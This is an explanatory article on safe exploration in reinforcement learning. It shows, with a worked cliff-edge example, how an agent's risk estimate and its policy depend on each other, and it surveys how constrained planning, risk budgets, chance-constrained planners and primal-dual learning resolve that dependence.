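# The circular dependence between an agent's risk estimate and its policy, and how safe exploration and planning resolve it

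## Why a risk estimate and a policy depend on each other

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. An agent that controls a chemical plant or a robot working beside people can do real damage while it is still learning. Research on safe exploration looks for ways to let such an agent learn while rarely or never entering dangerous situations. Most of these methods need an estimate of how likely an action is to end badly. That probability depends on what the agent does afterwards, and a cautious agent uses the estimate to decide what to do afterwards. This circularity makes the probability hard to define, even for a planner with a perfect model of its surroundings.

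### States, actions and unsafe states

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each possible next state after taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a randomised one can choose among several. The agent usually looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards may count for less.

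In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) use "error states" for unsafe states that end the agent's control once entered. They define a state's risk under a given policy as the probability that a run starting there ends in an error state. Their motivating example is a chemical plant, where the yield is the reward and an explosion is the error state. If an engineer added a very large penalty for explosions to the reward, the best policy would mostly avoid them, but the engineer could not read the probability of an explosion from the penalised reward or directly hold it below a chosen figure. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore keep risk separate from reward and let the user set a risk threshold. The aim is to maximise reward while keeping risk under that threshold, rather than to minimise risk.

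Methods that estimate expected reward can also estimate risk. Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 1 the first time it enters an error state, and no other penalties. The total penalty for a run is then either 1 or 0, so its expected value is the probability of failure. This probability depends on the risk horizon, which is the number of future steps over which failures count. The horizon may be fixed or infinite. If it is infinite, risk is the probability of *ever* entering an error state.

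### Three risks for one action

Write $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. In an unsafe state the risk is 1. In every other state, the risk under $\pi$ satisfies

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho^{\pi}(s'),\qquad \rho^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,\rho^{\pi}(s,a).$$

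The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, and the risk of a state is the average risk of the actions that the policy takes there. Together, these definitions give a recursive equation for the current risk in terms of the risk one step later. One computes the risk over a horizon of $m$ steps by starting with a function that is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and applying the equation $m$ times.

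When $\pi$ is the policy the agent is using, $\rho^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the *current-policy risk*, the risk of taking $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards. A learned function that predicts such a risk is called a safety critic. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains one with this recursion, and *Recovery RL* (2020) follows it. Both add a discount factor below 1, which multiplies the risk at each further step. This gives distant dangers less weight, so the estimate is below the true probability of failure whenever a possible failure is some steps away.

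*Fallback risk* uses the same recursion with another policy in it. Let $b$ be a fallback policy, fixed in advance, to which the agent can switch when it must get to safety. Then

$$\rho^{b}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho^{b}(s'),\qquad \rho^{b}(s)=\sum_{a}b(a\mid s)\,\rho^{b}(s,a).$$

This is the risk of trying $a$ once and then handing control to the fallback. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a "safe-arrival" value with the same structure. It rates an arbitrary first action, assuming that a dedicated policy takes over from the second step and steers the system towards a safe target set. The value is a score that also favours quick arrival, so it is not a plain probability.

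For *best-case risk* a minimum replaces the average over the policy's actions:

$$\rho^{\min}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho^{\min}(s'),\qquad \rho^{\min}(s)=\min_{a}\rho^{\min}(s,a).$$

An action's best-case risk is its risk if every later action keeps risk as low as possible. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute this risk over an unlimited horizon and block an action when its risk is too far above that of the safest available action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a horizon of $h$ steps instead. Its rule normally allows an action if the chance of a safe run, with the safest behaviour afterwards, is at least $1-\theta$, so that the best-case risk is at most $\theta$. The literature has separate names for the two kinds of equation. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement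 Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026), for instance, calls the equation for a given policy a "self-consistency condition" and the equation for the optimal safety value a "Bellman equation".

Over an unlimited horizon, the equations can have several solutions, so they need a rule for selecting the right one. On a patch of safe ground that the agent never leaves, for example, the equation reduces to "risk equals risk", which every number between 0 and 1 satisfies. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that setting the value to 1 in every state always solves the equations, and that the true probability is the least solution. For the safe ground, this gives the correct risk of 0.

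Best-case risk is never higher than the other two risks. Over an unlimited horizon, this is because it is the minimum over all policies, including the current policy and the fallback policy. Over a fixed number of steps, it follows by induction. With no steps left, all three risks are 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. Suppose best-case risk is no higher than the others with $n$ steps left. With one more step, the best-case risk of each action is an average of values that are no higher, taken with the same transition probabilities, so it is no higher than the action's other two risks. The minimum over actions cannot exceed any average over actions, so best-case risk remains no higher than the others. Policies that use memory or randomness cannot get below this minimum because, as Chatterjee and colleagues note, deterministic policies without memory can reach it.

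If an action's best-case risk is over the threshold, therefore, no later behaviour can bring it back under. But an action whose best-case risk is under the threshold can still be far over it under the agent's actual policy. Fallback risk can be higher or lower than current-policy risk. For example, a clumsy emergency stop can be more dangerous than continuing with a careful policy, while a good one is less dangerous than continuing with a reckless policy.

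### The loop at a cliff edge

In this invented example, an agent stands at the edge of a cliff and has two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1 and carries a 0.01 probability of falling; otherwise the agent remains at the edge. "Leave" gives a reward of 0 and carries a 0.01 probability of falling on the way; otherwise the agent reaches safe ground for good. The agent may take an action only if the estimated probability of ever falling is at most the risk threshold of 0.05. It takes the permitted action with the highest reward.

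Suppose the agent always stays. Its risk $x$ at the edge then satisfies $x = 0.01 + 0.99x$, whose only solution is $x = 1$. (The chance of surviving $n$ steps is $0.99^n$, which approaches 0 as $n$ grows.) The threshold therefore rules out staying, so the agent must leave.

Suppose instead that the agent always leaves. The risk of staying once and then leaving is the chance of falling now plus the chance of surviving and then falling on the way out: $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0199$. This is below the 5% threshold, and staying earns more reward, so the agent stays. At the next step it faces the same choice and stays again. Its policy is therefore back to "always stay", whose risk is 1.

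| Policy assumed for later steps | Risk of staying now | Risk of leaving now | Action the agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0.01 | Leave |
| Always leave | 0.0199 | 0.01 | Stay |

In neither row does the action picked match the policy assumed. One can put this as a statement about the estimate alone. Let $e$ be the estimated risk of staying. If $e$ is at most 0.05, the agent stays, and the true risk of staying is 1. If $e$ is above 0.05, the agent leaves, and the true risk of staying once is 0.0199. A correct estimate would have to equal the risk that results from using it. But an estimate of 1 results in 0.0199, an estimate of 0.0199 results in 1, and no other number ever comes up as a true risk. No fixed choice of one action agrees with its own risk estimate, and more data cannot help, because every probability in the example is known exactly. (A policy that randomises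 between staying and leaving can escape the contradiction.)

Discounting or a shorter horizon can hide the contradiction. With the form of discounting that Srinivasan and colleagues use and a discount factor of 0.8, the estimated risk of "always stay" is about 0.038. Over five steps without discounting, it is 0.049. Both estimates are low enough to pass the threshold, so "always stay" is consistent with its own estimate even though the agent is still certain to fall eventually.

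Mitta and colleagues point to "a dependence between the agent's estimate" of risk and how the agent then picks its actions, and they call this a dilemma.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar loop, but it converges. The value of an action is the reward expected from it and everything after, so it depends on the policy, and the policy favours actions of high value. Policy iteration alternates between computing the value of the current policy and changing the policy to raise that value. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the fundamental algorithm for the unconstrained case. It converges because both steps concern the same quantity. At the cliff edge, the agent evaluates risk but chooses actions by reward, subject to a limit on risk. Switching from leaving the edge to staying gains reward but raises the risk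 of standing there from 0.01 to 1. Best-case risk avoids this problem for the same reason that ordinary value does. Its equation does not include reward, so the later actions in it minimise the same risk that the equation computes.

The jump also matters beyond this toy case. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) train two functions together: a joint value, which combines the task reward with safety and determines the policy, and a safety value, which rates that policy and caps the joint value. They prove that the update of the safety value is a contraction when the policy is held fixed, which means that each application brings any two candidate functions closer together by at least a fixed factor, so repeating it leads to a single answer. The update of the joint value is also a contraction when the safety value is held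 fixed. Their analysis gives no such guarantee when both change, because a tiny change in the joint value can switch the preferred action, and the safety value of the resulting policy may then jump. They do not claim that the combined iteration must fail. The cliff edge, with its hard threshold on a probability, is a simpler system in which the jump recurs at every round.

When a safety critic learns from experience, the circular dependence appears in its training data. Srinivasan and colleagues, who worked on simulated navigation, a four-legged robot and a robot hand, had to decide which policy's risk their critic should estimate. The training data include the agent's early, near-random behaviour. If reckless actions often follow a cautious one there, the critic scores the cautious action as dangerous, even though a better-behaved agent would have avoided harm. The right score depends on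 how the agent will behave once the critic constrains it, and nobody knows that before the critic exists.

Whether an action is acceptable can depend on what the agent would have done in states it never reaches on that run, as well as on what it does later. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.5. The agent goes to one of two states with equal probability. In each, one action is harmless and another always leads to the bad state. An agent that takes the dangerous action in only one of the two states reaches the bad state with probability 0.5, which is within the limit, but an agent that takes it in both always reaches the bad state. The dangerous action is therefore acceptable in the first state only if the agent would have taken the harmless action in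 the second.

This dependence is a problem for safety filters, which check each proposed action and replace those they judge unsafe. Heck and colleagues study such filters, which they call shields. A shield observes one path through a branching tree of possibilities, and it "must therefore make assumptions about what happens elsewhere in the tree". They prove that no shield can both hold every policy to the risk limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it.

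### A state that can stay safe and a policy that keeps it safe

Calling a state "safe" can mean two different things, which are often confused. Yang and colleagues separate them in their work on feasible policy iteration, which considers a deterministic system with a constraint that must hold at every step. A state is feasible if *some* policy satisfies the constraint from there on. A policy is feasible in a state if *that* policy does. Each policy's feasible region is the set of states it keeps safe. The maximum feasible region is the set of states that at least one policy can keep safe, so it contains the feasible region of every policy. Rao and colleagues use the same containment for systems that an adversary may disturb, where the largest safe set is called the viability kernel.

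*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a car that must keep a safe distance from the car ahead. If the car is going too fast, it may satisfy the constraint at the next step, but no policy can prevent a crash, because its brakes are limited and it will soon reach a point from which every action ends in a collision. If it is travelling more slowly at the same distance, it can brake in time. This second state is feasible because a policy that brakes keeps the car safe. But for an agent whose policy is to keep accelerating, the second state is as dangerous as the first.

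The maximum feasible region depends on the car, its brakes and the constraint, while a policy's feasible region also changes with the policy. The same tutorial compares two policies in an emergency-braking task, one after 50 training steps and one after 10,000. The earlier policy drives the car into a state from which a violation is inevitable, and the later one stays within its constraint. For a typical safe-learning algorithm, the feasible region starts small, because randomly initialised policies act unpredictably, and grows during training. An agent that relies on its current policy's feasible region is therefore relying on something that changes as it learns.

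In a finite system, a state is feasible in this strict sense when its best-case risk over an unlimited horizon is zero, and a policy is feasible there when its own risk from that state is zero. The cliff edge is not feasible, and neither is any policy there, because even leaving carries a 1% chance of a fall. If the 5% limit replaces strict safety, some policy meets the limit at the edge, because leaving has a risk of 1%, but the policy of always staying does not, because its risk is 100%.

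### Four ways out

Researchers resolve this circular dependence in four main ways. The first is to choose the whole policy and its risk together by solving a constrained Markov decision process, which means finding the policy with the most reward among those whose expected cost, such as the probability of failure, stays below a limit. The second is to update the two in turn, so that the agent re-estimates the risk of its current policy, adjusts the policy, and repeats this throughout learning. The third is to measure every action against a fallback policy fixed in advance, regardless of what the agent later does. The fourth is to assume that all later actions will be the safest available, as Mitta and colleagues do over a fixed number of steps.

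## Choosing the whole policy and its risk together

The contradiction at the cliff edge arises from computing the risk of one policy and then using that risk to choose a different policy. A planner with a complete model of its surroundings can instead solve for the policy and its risk together, as one solves two simultaneous equations. On this view, solving for both at once removes the circularity, because it came from the order of the calculation.

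The problem of choosing a policy and its risk together is a constrained Markov decision process. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) includes a limit on the probability of failure by assigning failure a cost of 1. Failure ends the run, so it can happen at most once, and the expected cost equals the probability of failure.

### A linear program over expected visits

How often an agent takes an action in a state depends on how often it visits the state and how likely its policy is to choose the action there. With both as unknowns, the equations contain products of unknowns and are awkward to solve. The remedy is to make the product itself the unknown. Let $x(s,a)\ge 0$ be the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ during a run. With $r(s,a)$ for the reward, the planner looks for the values of $x$ that maximise

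$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

These values must agree with the way the agent can move. Write $\mu(s')$ for the probability that a run starts in state $s'$. Then for every state $s'$ in which the agent still has something to decide,

$$\sum_{a} x(s',a)=\mu(s')+\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a).$$

The left side is the expected number of times the agent acts in $s'$, and the right side is the expected number of times it starts in or moves to $s'$. This flow constraint prevents the planner from counting visits that no sequence of actions could produce.

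Risk adds one more constraint. Let $u(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads straight into an unsafe state, and let $\delta$ be the risk threshold. Then

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,u(s,a)\le\delta .$$

The agent can enter an unsafe state at most once per run, so the sum is the probability that it ever does. *Safe Dynamic Programming* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2021) derives the same formula for a policy's risk, multiplying the expected visits to each state by the one-step probability of hitting the forbidden set from there, then adding the results. Replacing that probability with the reward gives the policy's total reward.

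All these expressions are linear in $x$, so a standard linear programming solver can find the best solution. In state $s$, the resulting policy takes action $a$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$. The planner needs no separate estimate of what happens after an action, because the expected visits already include everything that follows it. The method requires these expected visits to be finite, so Wisniewski and Bujorianu assume that every run eventually leaves the states in which the agent is still acting. For tasks without an end, planners usually discount later steps or cut the run off after a fixed number of steps.

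The only unknowns at the cliff edge are the expected number of stays $x_S$ and the expected number of departures $x_L$. A run starts at the edge, and each stay returns the agent there with probability 0.99, so the flow constraint is $x_S+x_L=1+0.99\,x_S$. Every action at the edge carries a 0.01 chance of a fall, so the 5% risk limit requires $0.01(x_S+x_L)\le 0.05$, or at most five expected visits to the edge. Maximising $x_S$ under both constraints gives $x_S=4/0.99\approx 4.04$ and $x_L\approx 0.96$. The agent should therefore stay with probability $4.04/5\approx 0.808$ each time it is at the edge.

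The two policies that produced the contradiction also satisfy the flow constraint. "Always stay" has $x_S=100$ and $x_L=0$, with a risk of 1, and "always leave" has $x_S=0$ and $x_L=1$, with a risk of 0.01. The linear program can pick any point on the line between them, and it picks the one where the risk is exactly 5%.

The randomised policy is consistent with its own risk estimate, since $0.01/(1-0.99\times 0.808)=0.05$. But it would fail the test in the original example, which compares the risk of each *action* with the threshold. Staying once and then following the randomised policy has a risk of $0.01+0.99\times 0.05=5.95\%$, which is too high. The policy's 5% is the weighted average of this risk and the 1% risk of leaving. So the linear program solves the problem partly by changing the constraint from the risk of each action to the risk of the whole policy, which lets single actions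 exceed the limit.

### Keeping a budget of risk

Many engineers do not want an agent to choose its actions at random when a mistake could be disastrous. Ayton and Williams mention that randomised policies are hard to execute reliably, especially with several agents, and that mission planners find deterministic ones easier to interpret and repeat. But finding the best deterministic policy is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential growth in computation time in the worst case, whereas the time needed to find the best randomised policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

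A deterministic policy that looks only at the current state must either always stay at the edge or always leave, and only leaving meets the risk limit. An agent with a memory can do much better by staying four times and then leaving, which exposes it to five chances of falling and a total risk of $1-0.99^5=4.9\%$. A fifth stay would raise the risk to 5.9%. The expected number of stays is 3.94, slightly less than the randomised policy achieves, because the plan uses slightly less risk than the limit allows.

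This agent takes different actions on its first and fifth visits, although the edge is the same both times, because the amount of risk it may still take has changed. Suppose the agent has a remaining allowance $d$, takes an action that fails immediately with probability $u$, and survives into a single possible next state. Its new allowance is $(d-u)/(1-u)$, where dividing by $1-u$ accounts for the agent now knowing that it survived. Over four stays, the allowance falls from 5% to 4.04%, 3.07%, 2.09% and then 1.10%. Leaving at that point has a 1% risk of failure, which is within the allowance, while staying once more and then leaving would have a 1.99% risk, which exceeds it.

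A planner that adds this number to the state description can again use ordinary dynamic programming, which computes the best action in each state from the values of the states that may follow. Without the number, the state "at the edge" covers situations that call for different actions. If an action can lead to several safe states, the planner must also decide how to divide the remaining allowance among them, since caution in one branch allows more risk in another. In the two-branch example by Heck and colleagues, danger is acceptable in one branch only if the agent avoids it in the other.

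Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use the same device for safety costs. They give the agent a budget $d$ for the total safety cost of a run and add the remaining budget $z$ to the state. It starts at $z_0=d$, and after each step

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-l(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_l},$$

where $l$ is the safety cost of the step and $\gamma_l$ is the discount factor for safety costs. While $z$ is at least zero, the agent pays the normal cost of its task. Once $z$ is negative, it pays a very large cost $n$ at every step instead. The constraint has now moved into the state and the cost, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on the altered problem. Sootla and colleagues prove that the altered problem satisfies a Bellman equation for any finite $n$. In the limit of an infinite $n$, a policy with finite expected cost keeps within the budget with probability 1.

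The budget here limits the costs that the agent has actually incurred in this run, while the allowance at the cliff edge limits the probability of a fall. If a fall costs 1 and the budget is 0.05, a single fall exceeds the budget, so the agent must find a policy under which it never falls, and no such policy exists at the edge. A designer who knew the one-step probabilities could instead assign each action a cost of 0.01. Without discounting, the budget would then allow exactly five actions, the four stays and the departure. But this requires a model of those probabilities, which reinforcement learning usually lacks.

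Sootla and colleagues added the budget to three standard algorithms and trained them to swing up a pendulum while limiting the time it spent near an unsafe angle. They tested policies from five training runs on 100 trajectories each, and all the trajectories stayed within the budget. Methods that constrain only the average cost produced some trajectories that exceeded it. In a harder navigation task with dozens of state variables, a few of the budgeted agent's trajectories also exceeded the limit, so the guarantee of staying within the budget with probability 1 holds for the ideal problem but only approximately for trained networks.

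They also removed the budget from the state while keeping the large penalty. On a double pendulum, the agent then became overcautious, left much of its budget unused and did its task badly. The removal did little harm on the single pendulum, where the runs all began near the same position. The remaining budget at a given moment was therefore much the same in every run, and the agent hardly needed it as an input. The method requires an extra state variable for every constraint and does not protect against violations during training. *Sauté RL* treats a single constraint over a run, while *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends the approach to tasks that never end, where the aim is a high average reward per step.

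### Planning under partial observation

So far the agent has always known its state. A robot with noisy sensors has only a belief, a probability for each state it might be in. Planners model such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, and commonly convert them into ordinary Markov decision processes by treating the belief as the state. In this literature, the risk under a policy is called execution risk, the probability that the agent fails now or later, given its current belief and the policy. A limit on execution risk is called a chance constraint.

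The number of reachable beliefs grows too fast for a linear program to include them all. Wisniewski and Bujorianu warn that their global methods may be impractical even for large sets of ordinary states. The alternative is to search forward from the present belief through a tree of actions and observations. But the risk constraint makes the choices in one branch depend on those in the others. Ayton and Williams write that the best action "depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy", which the search has not yet found.

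Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, introduce RAO\*, a planner that uses optimistic estimates for unexplored branches. For each branch it uses a lower bound on the execution risk, so the true risk is at least that high. If a partial plan breaks the risk limit even with these lower bounds, every way of completing it would too, so the planner discards it. A second optimistic estimate, for reward, directs the search towards plans that may be worth completing. If run to the end, RAO\* finds the best deterministic policy over a fixed number of steps. Santana and colleagues applied it to restoring a power supply and to autonomous science missions.

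Optimistic risk estimates can only rule plans out. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) notes that the pruning test is a necessary condition, so an action may pass it and still violate the chance constraint. This does no harm if the search finishes, but *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example of what can happen if it stops early. The risk limit is 2/3, and the planner counts the risk from one dangerous state as 0 because it has not yet explored that state. It may then choose an action that commits it to an overall risk of 3/4. The same paper proposes a planner that simulates many possible futures, then solves a linear program for a constrained Markov decision process on the explored part of the tree and returns a randomised choice of action.

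RAO\* also slows down badly when its lower bounds are weak. Ayton and Williams point out that it may have to recompute the best policy each time it adds states to the tree, and in the worst case it goes through every possible policy. Their planner, Vulcan, assumes that the agent can observe its state and cuts the ties between branches with a stricter rule. For every run without a failure that the policy might produce, it takes the one-step risks $u_i$ along the way and requires that

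$$\frac{1-\prod_i(1-u_i)}{\prod_i(1-u_i)}\le\delta .$$

The numerator is the chance of failing somewhere along that sequence of actions. Dividing by the denominator raises this value to make up for failed runs, which count as zero. Ayton and Williams prove that this quantity, averaged over all runs, equals the policy's execution risk. If the quantity is within the limit for every run, the policy's risk must be too, so the planner can check each run without knowing the rest of the policy.

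Vulcan loses some reward as a result. At the cliff edge, four stays and a departure give $0.0490/0.9510=5.15\%$, so Vulcan would reject this plan, although its true risk is 4.9%, and choose three stays instead. In the tests by Ayton and Williams, the average loss was a few percent, and Vulcan ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that go through the whole state space. In three minutes, it found a policy for a problem with about $3.5\times10^{13}$ states.

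*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) replaces hand-made bounds with learned estimates. Its neural network takes a summary of the belief and outputs the expected reward, a probability for each action, and the probability of failure. The planner uses these in Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. After a batch of simulated missions, the method labels each belief "failed" if a failure occurred at that point or later in the mission, and trains the network on these labels. The improved network then guides the next batch. The policy and the risk estimate therefore improve in alternation, so *ConstrainedZero* addresses the joint problem but does not solve it exactly.

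Within the tree, the planner combines an action's immediate failure probability $p$ with the estimate $p'$ for the belief that follows, using $p+\kappa(1-p)p'$, where $\kappa$ is a discount on future risk. It then averages the results over its simulations, so the estimate reflects the behaviour that the search explored. Moss and colleagues contrast this with an earlier planner that passed the best-case estimate up the tree.

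Early risk estimates may put every action above a fixed threshold, so that none qualifies. ConstrainedZero instead gives each belief its own threshold, which starts at the target $\Delta_0$. If the latest estimate is over the threshold, the planner raises the threshold by $\eta(1-\Delta_0)$, where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Otherwise it lowers it by $\eta\Delta_0$. The adjusted threshold stays between the lowest and highest risk estimates among the actions tried, so at least one action always qualifies. The planner also never applies a threshold stricter than the target.

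Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent with noisy position readings must stop near a target. In the second, one aircraft must avoid another. In the third, an operator injects carbon dioxide underground without letting it leak. They ran each version 100 times.

| Task | Target failure rate | Failures, adaptive threshold | Return, adaptive threshold | Failures, fixed threshold | Return, fixed threshold |
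|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a target | 1% | 1% | 13.07 | 66% | 27.47 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1% | 0% | −0.74 | 3% | −1.00 |
| Carbon dioxide storage | 5% | 5% | 2.62 | 69% | 6.18 |

Agents are safer with a threshold that can only become looser than the target, which seems odd at first. Moss and colleagues credit the feedback from the outcomes of the agent's actions, but the way the planner applies the threshold may also contribute. The planner multiplies an action's score by 1 if its estimated risk is within the threshold and by 0 otherwise. When every action exceeds a fixed threshold, all scores are therefore 0 and the risk estimates no longer influence the choice.

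Another result bears on the circular dependence. An agent that looked one step ahead and used only the learned failure probability failed in 80% of the runs of the stopping task. The network had learned this probability from missions in which the full planner chose the actions, so there was no reason for it to hold for an agent that acted differently. (In the other two tasks this agent never failed, but in the carbon dioxide task it also earned nothing.)

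The main results are encouraging, but 100 runs is a small sample for targets this low. One failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of several percent. Moss and colleagues also concede that adaptation can miss the target when the planner uses approximations, even though the statistical method behind the adaptation has a convergence guarantee.

### Learning without a model

All of these planners need a model, or at least a simulator, and errors in it lead directly to errors in the estimated risk. If each action at the cliff edge actually had a 2% chance of a fall instead of the modeled 1%, the agent that stays with probability 0.808 would fall in 9.6% of runs.

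Primal-dual learning is the version of the joint problem for an agent that does not know the transition probabilities. It puts a price on risk and adjusts the price during learning. The quantity to maximise is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\text{expected reward of }\pi-\lambda\,(\text{risk of }\pi-\delta),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

where the price $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. In the "primal" step, the learner changes the policy to increase $L$. In the "dual" step, it raises $\lambda$ if the risk is above the threshold and lowers it if the risk is below. Both steps use only experience of rewards and failures.

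Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, had to change the constraint to make this work. They want the agent to stay in a safe set throughout a run with probability at least $1-\delta$, but a learner cannot easily improve a policy with respect to that probability. They therefore constrain the average share of time steps spent in the set, which can be treated like an ordinary reward. This constraint is weaker, so they tighten the limit to compensate. For a run of 100 steps and a 5% limit on failure, the agent may spend at most 0.05% of its time outside the set. The expected number of steps outside is then at most 0.05, and so is the probability of ever leaving. The bound is cautious because a run with ten steps outside the set counts ten times, even though it is only one failure.

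They also prove that the duality gap can be made as small as desired if the class of policies is rich enough, so adjusting the penalty can achieve practically the same reward as solving the constrained problem directly. Wisniewski and Bujorianu prove that there is no gap for known models. Ayton and Williams, however, say that for some problems no fixed penalty for failure leads to the best policy. In their example, an agent chooses among three actions with rewards of 5, 6 and 10 and failure probabilities of 1%, 2% and 5%, and the permitted risk is 0.4% for each unit of reward. The third action exceeds this limit, so the second is the best permitted choice. But no fixed penalty makes the second action score highest, because the third does when the penalty is below 125 and the first does when it is above 125.

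The two claims are compatible because they concern different sets of policies. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the first and third actions earns 7.5 on average with a risk of 3%, exactly the risk the rule permits for that reward, and does better than the second action. A risk penalty of 125 makes the first and third actions tie, so an agent using that penalty can choose this mixture. Penalising risk therefore works when the agent may randomise, but it can fail when randomising is not allowed.

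At the cliff edge, the two actions tie when the penalty for falling is about 101. The best response is to stay forever if the penalty is lower and to leave at once if it is higher. A learner that jumped to the best response every round would measure a risk of 1 and raise the penalty, then measure a risk of 0.01 and lower it, alternating between the two policies in the original contradiction. Taking small steps and allowing the policy to randomise reduce these swings. Either way, if the penalty starts at zero, the agent has to fall before it learns how large the penalty should be.

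### Safe on average

Suppose the learner that goes back and forth keeps both policies and draws one at the start of each run: "always stay" with probability 0.04, otherwise "always leave". It then has the same risk (5%), expected number of stays (4.04) and expected visits as the policy that the linear program found. The two are therefore the same solution to the linear program, even though in about one run out of 25 this agent stays at the edge until it falls.

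| Behaviour at the cliff edge | Expected stays | Risk at the start | Highest risk at any visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with probability 0.808 each time | 4.04 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Stay four times, then leave | 3.94 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Stay three times, then leave (Vulcan's rule) | 2.97 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Draw "always stay" or "always leave" at the start | 4.04 | 5.0% | 100% |

Sootla and colleagues found something similar in trained agents. On the double pendulum, they used two methods that constrain the average cost, one of them primal-dual. The agents learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and to be careful from others. Their average cost was within the limit, but the cost of single runs varied widely.

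Another option is to require the risk to be below the threshold in every state, with a separate multiplier for each, as Wisniewski and Bujorianu do. This rules out the agent that picks its policy at random at the start, provided the state records which policy it picked. But it can also make a reasonable problem unsolvable. If every available plan has a 1% chance of leading to a state from which even the safest behaviour fails half the time, that state adds only 0.5 percentage points to the risk at the start. A policy can still meet a 5% limit on its overall risk, but no policy can meet a 5% limit in every state.

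## Learning the risk of the current policy while it changes

A learner can also alternate between updating its policy and updating its risk estimate, as policy iteration does with reward. This approach bases the risk estimate on the later actions the agent would actually take. Each policy change then makes the estimate slightly out of date, and these methods differ mainly in how they keep that from causing harm.

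### One weight between reward and risk

Geibel and Wysotzki built an early learner of this kind. They consider only deterministic policies, for efficiency and because such an agent is easier to predict. They score each policy by

$$\xi\,V^{\pi}(s)-\rho^{\pi}(s),$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ and $\xi\ge 0$ is a weight. At $\xi=0$ only risk counts, and at large values reward dominates.

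The learner keeps two estimates for every action in every state, $Q(s,a)$ for reward and $\rho(s,a)$ for risk. Suppose action $a$ brings it from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$. It looks up the action $a^*$ with the best weighted score in $s'$ and then updates both estimates:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma\,Q(s',a^*)\,],$$
$$\rho(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\rho(s,a)+\alpha\,\rho(s',a^*).$$

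Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ is the discount factor for reward, and $\rho(s',a^*)$ is set to 1 if $s'$ is an error state. Both updates use the next action the agent currently prefers, so the risk estimate follows the agent's own policy.

For a fixed weight $\xi$, the contradiction at the cliff edge cannot arise, because the learner evaluates and chooses actions by the same weighted score. If reward and risk have the same discount factor, the score is equivalent to an ordinary reward with a penalty of $1/\xi$ for failure, and the usual convergence results apply under mild conditions. To choose $\xi$, Geibel and Wysotzki start at zero, which gives a policy of roughly minimum risk and shows whether any policy can meet the limit. They then raise $\xi$ in small steps, let the policy settle after each one, and stop when the risk in some state exceeds the limit.

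At the cliff edge, the two actions tied at a penalty of 101, which corresponds to a $\xi$ of about 0.0099. When $\xi$ passes that value, the best deterministic policy switches from leaving to staying. Staying breaks the limit, so the search ends and the agent keeps the policy of leaving, which earns nothing.

Geibel and Wysotzki found a smaller trade-off between reward and risk in a grid of 36 squares. Eleven squares along two sides were error states, and one of the two goals was beside them. Each move had a 21% chance of going in a wrong direction, and the risk limit was 13%. The minimum-risk policy met the limit from all 25 other squares and had an average value of 0.442. The highest-reward policy had an average value of only 0.46 and exceeded the limit from two squares. The algorithm stopped at $\xi=0.64$ with a policy between these two that met the limit everywhere.

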